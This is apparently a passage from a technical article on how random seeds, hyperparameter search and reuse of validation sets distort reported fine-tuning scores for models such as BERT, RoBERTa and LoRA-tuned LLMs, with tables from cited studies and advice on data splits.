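| CoLA | Default | 25.6 | 45.6 | 64.6 |
| CoLA | Mixout | 20.9 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
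| CoLA | Correction and 20 epochs | 1.8 | 62.1 | 65.3 |

On RTE, the default recipe has a smaller standard deviation than Mixout, but only because most of its runs failed in the same way. Its average accuracy is below the 53% a model gets by always giving the most common answer. Reporting only its standard deviation of 4.5 would make the worst recipe in the table look fairly stable.

The best-of-25 column is just as misleading. Mixout's best RTE run beats the new recipe's best by 3.3 points, although the new recipe is better on average and far more reliable. The inflation formula assumed the same noise for every configuration. When the noise differs, a search that keeps the highest score can favour a noisy configuration over one that is better on average.

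The same settings can also produce different amounts of noise in different experiments. On CoLA, Mosbach and colleagues' default recipe has a standard deviation of 25.6 points, which is consistent with about six of the 25 runs scoring zero. Dodge and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs and got 10.1 points, which is consistent with a failure rate of only 2% or 3%. The listed settings don't explain the difference, which may come from the library version or from some default that neither paper mentions. This discrepancy is a good reason to measure training noise in one's own code instead of copying a figure from a paper.

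The new recipe doesn't remove all training noise. RTE still has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, even though the runs reach almost zero training loss. Mosbach and colleagues plotted 450 RTE models, trained with various settings and seeds, and found that models with nearly the same training loss could differ noticeably in validation accuracy, which means they generalised differently. The instability also depends on the model, as they saw failures with RoBERTa and ALBERT too, but none with the smaller version of BERT.

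Zhang and colleagues recommend trying five or ten seeds. They split the validation set in half, one half for choosing a model and the other for testing it. Then they drew some of their 50 models at random, picked the one with the best validation score, noted its test score, and repeated this 1,000 times. When they drew too many models, the average test score fell, which they attribute to overfitting the validation half. The evidence for the fall is weak, however. With many draws, nearly every repetition picks the same model, so the average depends on how that one model happened to do on the test half, which for RTE is about 139 sentence pairs.

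### RoBERTa on thirteen tasks

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, repeated the exercise with the large version of RoBERTa on seven GLUE tasks and six from SuperGLUE, a harder successor. They trained with five seeds per task. They also measured agreement, the share of examples on which two models trained with different seeds give the same answer, averaged over all ten pairs of seeds. (For STS-B, which asks for a similarity rating, the score and the agreement are both correlations.)

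| Task | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁵) | Average score | Standard deviation | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 1 | 92.02 | 0.07 | 96.0 |
| QNLI | 2 | 94.53 | 0.16 | 96.8 |
| BoolQ | 1 | 85.05 | 0.24 | 94.8 |
| STS-B | 4 | 92.19 | 0.30 | 98.5 |
| RTE (GLUE) | 1 | 84.04 | 0.47 | 92.8 |
| CoLA | 1 | 64.51 | 0.64 | 94.2 |
| SST | 2 | 95.73 | 0.71 | 98.1 |
| MRPC | 2 | 90.34 | 0.93 | 92.2 |
| CB | 2 | 98.80 | 1.10 | 91.6 |
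| WiC | 1 | 68.40 | 2.83 | 79.1 |
| MultiRC | 2 | 79.01 | 12.21 | 76.2 |
| COPA | 3 | 73.20 | 12.83 | 67.6 |
| RTE (SuperGLUE) | 2 | 69.60 | 18.22 | 71.8 |

The paper calls the spread a variance, but its formula takes a square root, so the figures are standard deviations. Mistaking the 18.22 in the last row for a variance would give a standard deviation of 4.3 points, less than a quarter of the real one.

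RTE appears in both collections, with a standard deviation of 0.47 points in GLUE and 18.22 in SuperGLUE. Three runs at about 84% and two at about 50% would produce roughly the SuperGLUE figures, so two of the five runs probably failed. The learning rate was twice as high in the SuperGLUE runs, and all three tasks with a spread above 10 points used 0.00002 or more. That fits the earlier findings about steps that are too large, but it doesn't prove that the learning rate caused the failures, because other tasks were stable at the same rate and the paper lists evaluation sets of different sizes for the two versions of RTE.

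Zhou and colleagues don't report failed runs, but their MultiRC results indicate that one run failed. On this task, which asks whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct, the standard deviation is 12.21 points for accuracy but only 0.65 for F1. Average recall (the share of correct answers that the model recognises) is 68.2, with a standard deviation of 38.2. One run that never answered "yes" and four runs with a recall of about 85% would produce those recall figures. F1 is not well defined for a run that never answers "yes", so the software probably left that run out of the F1 average, and the F1 column doesn't show the failure.

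Like many GLUE papers, this one uses the development set for both validation and testing. Its authors looked for settings that would reproduce RoBERTa's published scores on that set, and they list one of the five seeds for each task among those settings, such as 42 for MRPC and 72 for CoLA. Their replication scores are 0.1 to 1.2 points higher than the five-seed average on all seven GLUE tasks. We would expect this from selection inflation if they picked each seed by its score.

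Two entries in the paper can't be right. On a task with two possible answers, the share of examples that both models get right must equal their average accuracy minus half their disagreement rate. For MRPC this gives 86.4%, but the paper reports 52.33% and uses it as evidence that MRPC is less reproducible than its accuracy suggests. For CB, two models that are each about 99% accurate can disagree on at most about 2% of examples, but the paper reports 8%. The agreement figures for the other tasks fit their accuracies closely.

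Models trained with different seeds can get the same score but make different mistakes. Agreement between models captures this difference, which the standard deviation of accuracy misses. On GLUE's RTE, the five accuracies are within about a point of each other, yet any two of the models disagree on about 20 of the 277 sentence pairs. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether any of their five seeds, including the popular 42, did best across tasks, and found no sign of it.

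### Which source of noise is largest

Seeds are only one source of noise. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured several sources on five problems, including BERT on RTE and SST. For each source, they trained the model 200 times, changing only that source. This required seeding every part of the program separately and using one type of GPU, since different GPUs gave different results.

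Resampling the data produced the most variance. Each resample was a new training set drawn at random from the pooled examples, with repeats allowed, and the examples not drawn were used for testing. The variance from initialisation was generally less than half of that, and about the same as the variance from the data order. The paper also reports 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials with each of three search methods. On average, results varied about as much from one search to another as from one initialisation to another. These variances overlap and don't add up to a total. The paper lists a default standard deviation of 0.2 for the new layer's starting weights, ten times the usual 0.02, which may also affect the RTE figures.

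Bouthillier and colleagues found that a simple formula accounts for most of the noise from resampling. If a model's true accuracy is p and it gets each of n test examples right or wrong independently, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

This is the evaluation-set noise of a single score. For a model with 73% accuracy on RTE's 277 examples, it is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 277), or 2.7 points. For RoBERTa's 84% on the same examples it is 2.2 points, and for 94% on SST's 873 examples it is 0.8 points. So BERT's evaluation-set noise on RTE is about as large as the training noise that remains after correcting the optimiser (2.5 to 2.7 points). On SST, it is almost three times the 0.28 points that Dodge and colleagues measured for seeds.

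Bouthillier and colleagues drew new examples for every run, whereas all the trials in one search share the same validation set, so an easy set raises all their scores alike. Resampling noise therefore describes how far a published score might be from the model's accuracy on new data. It overstates how much the choice of examples affects comparisons between configurations in a search, so it doesn't show that this choice matters more than the seed when the search picks a winner.

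Some of the apparent seed noise is also luck with the examples. Two of the RoBERTa models disagree on about 20 RTE pairs, and exactly one is right on each. If the models are equally good overall, each of these pairs is a coin toss, so the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 pairs. That is 1.6 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 points between seeds. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.47 points, little more than one sentence pair. Their five seeds probably landed close together by luck, so anyone planning an experiment on RTE should assume a larger spread.

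### Larger and newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated a 625-run experiment on a current large model. Most recent papers use three to six seeds, usually with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices.

In many of these papers the spread is a point or two. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) mainly tests a method that trains an input image instead of weights, but it also reports LoRA results for a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. Over three seeds, LoRA's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.6 points on four question-answering and arithmetic tasks. On a fifth task, three seeds of the image method scored anywhere from 68.4% to 83.2%, while LoRA stayed within 1.6 points. *Routing by Analogy* (2026) gives standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.9 points for a fine-tuned OLMoE model on three knowledge tests.

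The training recipe affects the variation between seeds as much here as it did for BERT. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), plain LoRA fine-tuning scored 52.0% to 52.2% on trivia questions over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. A more elaborate recipe averaged 67.5% on the same questions over four seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. For the paper's full method, the original run scored 69.2%, and two reruns of its last stage with other seeds scored 67.7% and 67.2%. Selection would produce this pattern, but the original run would also beat both reruns one time in three by chance alone.

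*How Small Can You Go?* (2026) tests LoRA on a 60-million-parameter model that writes database queries. With the smallest added matrices (rank 2), the standard deviation over three seeds was 6.3 points, compared with 0.8 for training all the weights. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for detecting unsafe prompts, over 15 seeds. At learning rates fixed in advance, the two methods' standard deviations differed by a factor of five, and some LoRA runs were unusually bad. At learning rates chosen by tuning, every LoRA run was within a point of the median for full fine-tuning. A search therefore often compares configurations with very different amounts of noise, and you can't tell which are noisy from the single score it records for each.

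In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report another large effect of the seed on accuracy. They used LoRA to teach models to reason in Greek, and spent weeks comparing training data and recipes. Then they retrained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with two more seeds. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points. That range was larger than any of the differences between recipes they had been trying to interpret, and they withdrew five conclusions.

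The three scores look more like an occasional bad run than an even spread. In the bad run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. All three runs reasoned in Greek every time. The bad run is milder than BERT's failures on RTE, but it has the same effect on a search that tries each configuration once.

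Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error of a 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points and call training noise roughly twice as large. They seem to have compared the 3.4 with the 7.7-point range, which is a different kind of quantity. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard deviation from sampling is 1.7, against 4.4 for the three runs. With only three runs, the interval for that 4.4 is 2.3 to 27.7, as they point out. Even 2.3 is larger than 1.7, but how much larger training noise is remains very uncertain, and so does whether the ratio applies to other models.

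Seeds also affect how often a fine-tuned model fulfills unsafe requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on harmless instruction data, then tested them on 440 unsafe requests. After four epochs, the share that a one-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds, a difference of about 40 requests. This was the widest gap among dozens of combinations of model, dataset, epoch and generation setting, so it isn't typical. The models also generated their answers with some randomness, so Fraser and colleagues had to repeat the test with that randomness switched off to isolate the effect of the training seed.

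In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model and an 11-billion-parameter model with three seeds each, then tested them for 32 human-like reasoning biases, such as being swayed by how a question is worded. The bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. But bias scores run from −1 to 1 and accuracy from 0 to 1, so the slightly larger spread doesn't show that the biases are more sensitive to the seed than accuracy is.

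A fixed seed may not remove any of this noise. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a small model, phi-1.5, had a standard deviation of 0.25 points across six runs with different seeds and 0.24 across three runs with the same seed. The training used GPU operations that don't repeat exactly, and these produced about as much variation as changing the seed did. The same experiment shows how unreliable a noise estimate from three runs can be. After three seeds, the variance of the paper's method was 71 times that of the method it was compared with, with a p-value of 0.03. The ratio fell to 1.9 after one more run of each method, and to 1.2 with six runs each.

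## Choosing on one dataset and reporting on another

If a researcher reruns a configuration with new seeds but scores it on the same examples used to choose it, the score still partly reflects luck with those examples. GLUE papers often do this. Researchers disagree about how much harm it does. One group argued in 2022 that the practice had misled people about a whole family of training methods. Another trained 36,000 models in 2026 to measure the effect, and found that it raised scores by a point or two but almost never changed which model came out ahead.

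### Why GLUE results often come from the validation set

GLUE's hidden test sets would be better for reporting. RTE's has about 3,000 examples, which cuts the sampling error of a score near 73% from 2.7 points on the validation set to 0.8. But GLUE allows only two submissions a day, and each submission scores one trained model, so comparing five methods with 20 seeds each would take 50 days. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran a comparison of that size in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* and made their own data splits because they had too many models to submit. *EmbBERT* (2025), a paper on a language model that fits in 2 MB of memory, uses the validation set as its test set because the test labels aren't public, and cites earlier work that did the same.

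Fregonara and colleagues trace the habit to *BERT* and *RoBERTa*, but the two papers used different methods. *BERT* (2018) picked the best of four learning rates for each task on the validation set, which many papers call the development set. Because the large version of the model was sometimes unstable on small datasets, *BERT* also trained it several times with different data orders and starting weights and kept the run with the best validation score, which is a search over seeds. But the GLUE scores in the main results table come from the hidden test set, so *BERT* chose on one set and reported on another. *RoBERTa* is a clearer example of using one set for both. According to Fregonara and colleagues, it kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reported results on the same examples.

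### Stopping on the reporting examples

Chen and colleagues studied methods that train only a small number of weights and freeze the rest of the model. They tested LoRA, adapters (small modules inserted into each layer), prefix tuning (trained vectors added to each layer's input) and BitFit (which trains only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds). Several earlier papers on adapters and prompt-based methods such as prefix tuning had used the validation set both to decide when to stop training and to report the result.

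To measure this effect, Chen and colleagues split RTE's 277 validation pairs into two halves and scored every model on the second half. They chose the stopping point on the first half in one version of the experiment and on the second half in the other. In both versions, they trained RoBERTa-base on the same data for up to 50 epochs and stopped after ten epochs in a row without improvement. Each figure below is the mean of 20 runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

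| Method | Stopping point chosen on the other half | Stopping point chosen on the reporting half | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 79.3 (1.9) | 79.6 (2.2) | 0.3 |
| Adapter | 76.6 (3.6) | 78.4 (3.7) | 1.9 |
| LoRA | 75.1 (3.3) | 77.7 (4.6) | 2.6 |
| BitFit | 66.8 (13.0) | 68.2 (13.7) | 1.4 |
| Prefix tuning | 57.8 (4.9) | 67.2 (11.4) | 9.4 |

These runs chose the epoch with the best accuracy. When Chen and colleagues chose the epoch with the lowest loss instead, full fine-tuning scored 78.9 both ways and prefix tuning still gained 8.6 points.

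Prefix tuning probably gained so much because many of its runs had barely learned the task. Such a model's accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch, and each answer in the half is worth 0.7 points, so the best of many epochs can be well above the typical one. Prefix tuning's standard deviation also more than doubled, so some runs gained far more than others. The 9.4 points are only a rough measure, because Chen and colleagues describe a single division into halves, and averaging over 20 seeds doesn't remove the luck of which pairs landed in which half.

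The five methods rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them change. Prefix tuning's deficit to full fine-tuning shrinks from 21 points to 12. The order would change if only one method had the advantage. LoRA's 77.7 would then beat the adapter's 76.6, and prefix tuning's 67.2 would narrowly beat BitFit's 66.8.

For their main comparison, Chen and colleagues held out 10% of each training set to choose the stopping point and reported results on the official validation set. They covered twelve tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, with 20 seeds per task (ten for the four largest), and used a grid search to set the learning rate, batch size and each method's own settings. The table gives average scores by training set size.

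| Tasks | Full fine-tuning | Adapter | LoRA | BitFit | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 examples (3 tasks) | 62.7 | 69.0 | 70.6 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 (5 tasks) | 79.8 | 79.4 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
| Over 10,000 (4 tasks) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 90.4 |

Earlier work had reported that prefix tuning was about as good as full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found it far behind on most tasks, and the other three methods beat full fine-tuning only on the smallest datasets. The papers that had reported good results for prefix tuning gave the score of a single run, and when Chen and colleagues looked at the best of their own runs, prefix tuning again came close to full fine-tuning on most tasks. Because they both chose on one dataset and reported on another, and averaged over many seeds, their results don't show how much of the new ranking comes from each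 change.

Two rows of the detailed results also need care. On WSC, one of the three smallest tasks, four of the five methods score 63.46 with no variation over 20 seeds, as you'd expect from models that always give the same answer. The lighter methods' advantage on small tasks therefore comes from the other two, CB and COPA. On SST, three methods score 94.15 with no variation over ten seeds, which is probably an error. Full fine-tuning still has the best average on each of the other three large tasks.

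### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fregonara and colleagues measured how much a researcher gains by choosing hyperparameters on the reporting set. They used three GLUE tasks (RTE, MRPC and CoLA) and two image benchmarks. On each GLUE task, they fine-tuned eight pretrained models with 12 to 142 million parameters. They ran 30 separate searches of 30 random trials for each model, or 7,200 trained models per task. Each search covered the learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), warm-up, number of epochs and seed.

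Each search began with a fresh split of the task's labelled examples into training, validation and test data. The researchers scored all 30 trained models on both the validation and test examples. They then compared the test score of the model that did best on validation with that of the model that did best on the test set. The difference is the gain from tuning on the test set. It can't be negative, because the second model has the highest test score of the 30, so the useful finding is its size. The table gives ranges across the eight models.

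| Task | Test examples | Gain from tuning on the test set (points) | Standard deviation between searches | Models that move up if only they are tuned on the test set | Models that move up if all are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 509 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 1.8 to 2.7 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

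The gain was smaller than the standard deviation between searches for 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. In 18 of the 40, the model would overtake a competitor if it alone had the gain. BERT's base version, for example, would rise from 67.9% to 69.6% on RTE and pass both ALBERT and XLNet. When every model had the gain, a model moved up in only two of the 40 combinations, each time past a neighbour at most 0.3 points away, and the best model stayed the same on every benchmark.

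The extra points don't reflect a better model. The researchers scored the winners from one image benchmark, CIFAR-10, on 2,000 new images. The configurations chosen on the test set averaged 86.12%, and those chosen on the validation set averaged 86.16%.

Comparing the gain with the standard deviation understates the gain's importance, because averaging over more runs reduces the noise but not the gain. For BERT on RTE, the average of 30 searches has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the gain of 1.75 points is about four times that.

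There are also reasons to think the gain is larger in practice. The experiment used 509 test examples for RTE, while the official validation set has 277, and its sets for MRPC and CoLA were also larger than the official ones. If the gain comes mostly from luck with the particular examples, it should be about a third larger on the official sets. The researchers also scored each trained model only once on each set, so they didn't test the effect of also picking the best checkpoint within each run, as the RoBERTa paper did. They acknowledge that they tested only random search. Bayesian search and manual tuning, which build on earlier scores, could overfit more.

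The gain also doesn't include luck with the seed, because the researchers scored both winners as finished models without retraining them. If a model is good partly because of its seed, that advantage raises both scores and cancels out, though it would disappear if somebody trained the configuration again.

Fregonara and colleagues asked whether the gain came from picking lucky seeds. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the gain from the settings, and on the three GLUE tasks they attributed 18% to 23% of the settings' combined effect to the seed. They concluded that tuning on the test set is not just a matter of finding a lucky initialisation. They may be right, but this analysis is weak support for that conclusion. A seed is an arbitrary number, so any pattern the model finds between its value and the gain is due to chance. The seed came out about as important as weight decay, which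 suggests that much of the apparent importance of the other settings is due to chance too.

The stable rankings are averages over 30 searches, whereas most papers use only one. Within a single search, tuning every model on the test set instead of validation data reversed the order of, on average, 2.5 of the 28 pairs of models on RTE, 3.6 on MRPC and 2.0 on CoLA. The order changed more between two searches on different splits, with 5.2, 7.2 and 4.0 pairs reversed even when the researchers tuned only on validation data.

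### When reuse changes a comparison

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, the order of the methods barely changed when every method had the same advantage, but often changed when only one did. The studies differ mainly in how evenly the advantage was spread. Fregonara and colleagues fine-tuned all eight models in full with the same recipe, so the models were similarly noisy and had similar, though not equal, gains. DistilBERT, the weakest model on RTE, gained 2.8 points and RoBERTa, the strongest, gained 1.3, which narrowed the gap between them from 14.6 points to 13.0. Chen and colleagues compared methods whose stability differed widely. Selection inflation grows with noise, so the advantage went mostly to the least reliable method.

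Reusing the validation set therefore carries little risk when the goal is only to rank several similar models, provided that every model gets the same number of trials and checkpoints and their scores differ by more than a point or two. Reuse is much riskier when comparing a new, unstable method with a well-understood baseline, because it inflates the unstable method's score more.

A score tuned on validation data can't be compared fairly with one tuned on test data, so Fregonara and colleagues suggest that anyone comparing with older test-tuned results also tune on test data and say so. This is reasonable, but it requires knowing how many trials and checkpoints were tried for the older results, and papers often omit those numbers.

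### Searching longer and doing worse on the test set

Liu and Wang (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameter Optimization for Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models*, compared validation scores with scores on GLUE's hidden test sets. They fine-tuned the base versions of ELECTRA and RoBERTa and asked whether automated search beats a grid search over the settings recommended in the models' papers, three for ELECTRA and six for RoBERTa. They tested random search, ASHA (which stops weak trials early), and ASHA combined with Bayesian search. Each method got the same GPU time as the grid search and ran three times per task, always with seed 42.

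The automated methods often did no better than the grid. On four of eight tasks, they gave ELECTRA a lower validation score than the grid did, probably because a handful of trials can't cover a wide range of settings. On MRPC, the automated searches reached an average validation accuracy of about 90.4%, compared with 89.2% for the grid, but on the test set they scored 87.3% to 87.5% and the grid scored 87.9%. Liu and Wang call this overfitting. They found it in nine of ELECTRA's 72 searches, seven of them on MRPC. Their list for RoBERTa contains 13 cases among 45 searches, though the caption gives the total as 11.

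These counts don't prove that searching did harm. If a search and the grid found equally good configurations, the search would still have a higher validation score but a lower test score about a quarter of the time by chance. The seven MRPC cases also share one grid result, so a lucky test score for the grid would make all of them look like overfitting.

When Liu and Wang gave random search four times as much GPU time to tune ELECTRA on RTE, its average validation accuracy rose from 82.2% to 83.9%, but its test accuracy fell from 75.6% to 74.6%. Grid search had 84.1% on validation and 76.8% on test. When random search tuned only the learning rate, its averages were 84.2% and 75.4%, so it matched grid search on validation data but was still behind on the test set.

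With more time and narrower search ranges, at least one automated method beat the grid in seven of the 13 combinations of model and task. Two of these were on WNLI, which asks what a pronoun refers to and has only 146 test examples. The grid scored 65.1% on it, the same as always answering "no", and the searches that beat the grid did so by at most about one answer. Liu and Wang also point out that the recommended settings may have come from extensive tuning. If so, the grid benefited from an earlier search that isn't included in its trial count.

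### One model, five scores

Even the grid search had much higher validation scores than test scores. ELECTRA scored 84.1% on validation and 76.8% on test for RTE, and 67.2 and 58.5 for CoLA. Choosing among three configurations can't produce gaps this large, so the validation examples must be easier for these models than the test examples. GLUE's splits don't always match. For example, Wang and colleagues note that the test set of QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same, has a different mix of answers from the training set. Liu and Wang tried to test this explanation by reshuffling QNLI and checking whether validation scores then predicted test scores better, but they compared only four trials, too few to tell.

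All three studies fine-tuned RoBERTa's base version on RTE, with these results:

| Study | Examples used for choosing | Examples used for reporting | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wang | Official validation set | The same set | 79.8 |
| Liu and Wang | Official validation set | Hidden test set | 73.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | Half of the validation set | The other half | 78.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | A tenth of the training set | Official validation set | 73.8 |
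| Fregonara and colleagues | Half of the left-out examples | The other half | 73.6 |

Separating the two sets doesn't fully explain the range, since the third row keeps them apart and still reaches 78.9%. That half may have been easy, as the score on a random half of the 277 pairs typically differs from the score on all of them by about 2.5 points. The training sets also differ. The same model's scores are six points apart, more than most of the differences between methods that papers report. If a researcher copies a baseline's score from a paper with another protocol, any difference from their own method's score may come from the protocol. It is safer to rerun the baseline on the researcher's own split.

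### Ways to divide a small dataset

Holding out part of the training set is the least compute-intensive way to keep the official validation set for reporting. On RTE, a tenth of the 2,490 training examples gives 249 for choosing among trials, about as many as the validation set has. Each trial still takes one training run, but the model trains on 10% less data. After choosing, the researcher can retrain on all 2,490 examples for the chosen number of epochs, but can't then use the held-out examples to decide when to stop.

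Splitting the validation set in half, as Chen and colleagues did, leaves the training data intact. But each half of RTE has only about 139 pairs, so a score near 73% has a standard error of 3.8 points.

A researcher can also split the training data at random several times, train each configuration on every split, and choose the one with the best average. *FewNLU* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a study of learning from very few examples, compared this method with four-fold cross-validation, using 64 labelled examples per task. Each of the four random splits used 32 examples for training and 32 for validation, while each cross-validation fold used 48 and 16. The chosen models did about equally well on test data, with averages of 79.0 and 78.7. But the rank correlation between validation and test scores across settings was 0.72 for repeated splits and 0.44 for cross-validation. Zheng and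 colleagues conclude that the difficulty of picking the best model limited performance more than the lack of training data. The pattern varied by task, and on RTE a scheme that validated on only eight examples at a time found better models than either method. Repeated splits average out some of the luck with both seeds and examples, but they multiply the computation needed for the search by the number of splits.

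Fregonara and colleagues used out-of-bootstrap splits, the resampling method of Bouthillier and colleagues. If the training set consists of N random draws from a pool of N examples, the chance that a given example never comes up is

(1 − 1/N)ᴺ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.368

so about 37% of the examples are left over, and the researchers divided these equally between validation and test data. For RTE's 2,767 examples that makes about 509 in each. The price is that the model sees only about 1,750 different training examples, many of them more than once. The scores are also not comparable with published ones, and one draw is as much a matter of luck as any other single split, so the method needs several draws.

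Nested selection repeats the whole search inside each fold, as Cawley and Talbot did in their last experiment. With five outer folds, the researcher sets one aside, runs the full search with cross-validation on the other four, retrains the winner on those four and scores it on the fifth. After five rounds, every example has been used once for reporting. With 30 configurations and three inner folds, this takes 450 training runs plus the five retrainings. Judging by the grid search times that Liu and Wang report, a run on RTE with a base-size model takes two to six minutes on one GPU, so the whole procedure would take about 15 to 42 GPU-hours. That is practical for BERT but not for a model that takes a day to fine-tune. The five rounds may also choose five different configurations, so the average score measures how well the search procedure works, and the researcher has to run the search once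 more on all the data to get a model to use.

The table compares these options for a search of 30 configurations on RTE. The sampling error is for a single score near 73%.

| Arrangement | Reporting examples | Sampling error (points) | Training runs in the search | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set for both purposes | 277 | 2.7 | 30 | An inflated score |
| Halved validation set | 139 | 3.8 | 30 | Precision in both choosing and reporting |
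| Tenth of the training set for choosing | 277 | 2.7 | 30 | 10% of the training data |
| Four random splits of the training set | 277 | 2.7 | 120 | Four times the computation, and some training data in each split |
| One out-of-bootstrap draw | 509 | 2.0 | 30 | 37% of the different training examples |
| Nested, five outer and three inner folds | 2,767 over all folds | About 0.8 | 450 | Fifteen times the computation |
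| Validation set for choosing, hidden test set for reporting | About 3,000 | 0.8 | 30 | One website submission for each reported run |

The option in the last row is one of the best for anyone with only a few models to report. One method with five seeds needs five submissions, which takes three days. For a dataset with no hidden test set, a slice of the training data is a good default, and repeated splits are worth the extra compute when the slice would have fewer than a few hundred examples.

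Any new split also has to keep related examples together. Wang and colleagues built QNLI by pairing each question with the sentences of a paragraph, so a random shuffle can put the same question in both the training and the reporting data. The official split of WNLI has a similar overlap. Some of its training and validation examples share a sentence but have opposite answers, so a model that memorises the training set gets those validation examples wrong. In a random split, overlap could just as easily raise scores, so it is safer to keep all examples that share a question or source sentence on the same side of the split.

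## Handling the seed while searching

A separate reporting set keeps luck with the examples out of the final score, but luck with the seed enters earlier, when each trial gets its random numbers. Researchers commonly handle it in one of four ways: they leave the trials unseeded, run them all on one fixed seed, let the search pick the seed along with the other hyperparameters, or train every configuration on several recorded seeds.

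### Four designs

In an unseeded search, luck in each trial affects which configuration is chosen and inflates the search score in full, and nobody can repeat the winning run. This does little harm if the researcher only wants to find a promising region of hyperparameters and discards the scores afterwards, as Lopez-Piqueres and colleagues did.

With one fixed seed, every configuration starts from the same new-layer weights and sees the training examples in the same order. Liu and Wang used seed 42 in every search. A fixed seed makes the comparison somewhat fairer, and only one seed has to be recorded for all the trials. But the chosen configuration then depends on that seed. Rerunning the search with the same seed mostly repeats its mistakes, so it can't serve as a check.

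Fregonara and colleagues made the seed one of the searched hyperparameters. Under random search, this gives the same distribution of scores as an unseeded search, because each trial still draws a fresh seed. The only improvement is that the log includes the winning seed. The design is worse under Bayesian search. If the sampler treats the seed as an ordinary number, a good result at seed 17 makes it favour seeds 16 and 18, which are unrelated to it. Declaring the seed as a list of unordered options fixes this, but the sampler still spends trials on seeds that were lucky with some other configuration.

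The last design trains each configuration on several seeds, such as 1, 2 and 3, and compares the averages. The search tests fewer configurations with the same compute, but the choice is less noisy and the search score is less inflated. The repeated runs also make it possible to measure how much each configuration varies. Every configuration should get the same seeds, so that an unusually good seed helps them all.

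The table applies the four designs to the running example, in which configurations differ by 1 point, the noise is 2 points and the budget is 30 runs. It assumes that all the noise comes from the seed and that a quarter of the noise variance is an effect each seed has equally on every configuration.

| Design | Configurations | Winner's real lead | Luck in the winner's lead | Luck shared by all scores (standard deviation) | Seed of the winning run known |
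|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseeded trials | 30 | 0.91 | 3.65 | None | No |
| One fixed seed | 30 | 1.02 | 3.06 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Seed chosen by random search | 30 | 0.91 | 3.65 | None | Yes |
| The same three seeds for each | 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.6 | Yes |

Under the assumed split, fixing the seed removes only about a sixth of the winner's luck. Running each configuration with three seeds removes 70% of it and also finds a slightly better configuration.

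### What a fixed seed cancels

Suppose that every trial uses the same seed. The score of configuration i is then

scoreᵢ = μ + aᵢ + b + cᵢ

where μ and aᵢ are the average and the configuration's real merit, as before. The old error term now has two parts. The part b is the luck that this seed brings to every configuration, for example because its starting weights are easy to train from. The part cᵢ is the luck of this particular pairing of seed and configuration. Comparing two configurations gives

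scoreᵢ − scoreⱼ = (aᵢ − aⱼ) + (cᵢ − cⱼ)

The shared luck b cancels out in the comparison but still affects the score. If seed 42 happens to be a point better than most, every score in the search is a point too high, and adding trials won't average that away. The pairing luck cᵢ affects both the comparison and the score.

How much a fixed seed helps therefore depends on how large b is relative to cᵢ. If half the variance were shared, the winner's real lead in the example would rise to 1.18 points and the part due to luck would fall to 2.36. If none were shared, fixing the seed would be no better than setting no seed.

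The shared part is probably small. Two configurations that differ only in learning rate have the same batches and dropout pattern at a given seed, but changing the batch size splits the same sequence of examples into different batches and changes how the random numbers for dropout are used. Changing the number of epochs changes the learning rate's decay schedule. After a few hundred updates, the runs may have little in common beyond their first step.

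The measurements so far point the same way, though none tests this directly. Dodge and colleagues found that, with the configuration fixed and the data order varied, the starting weights explained only about 9% of the variance on RTE. In *AQLoRA*, repeating a run with the same seed produced about as much spread as changing the seed, because some GPU operations don't repeat exactly. If rounding differences alone can spread one configuration's scores that widely, a new learning rate should spread them at least as much. The *AQLoRA* figure comes from three runs of one small model, so it is only a hint. Readers can test this on their own task by training five configurations on the same five seeds. If b is large, the same seeds will score best for all five.

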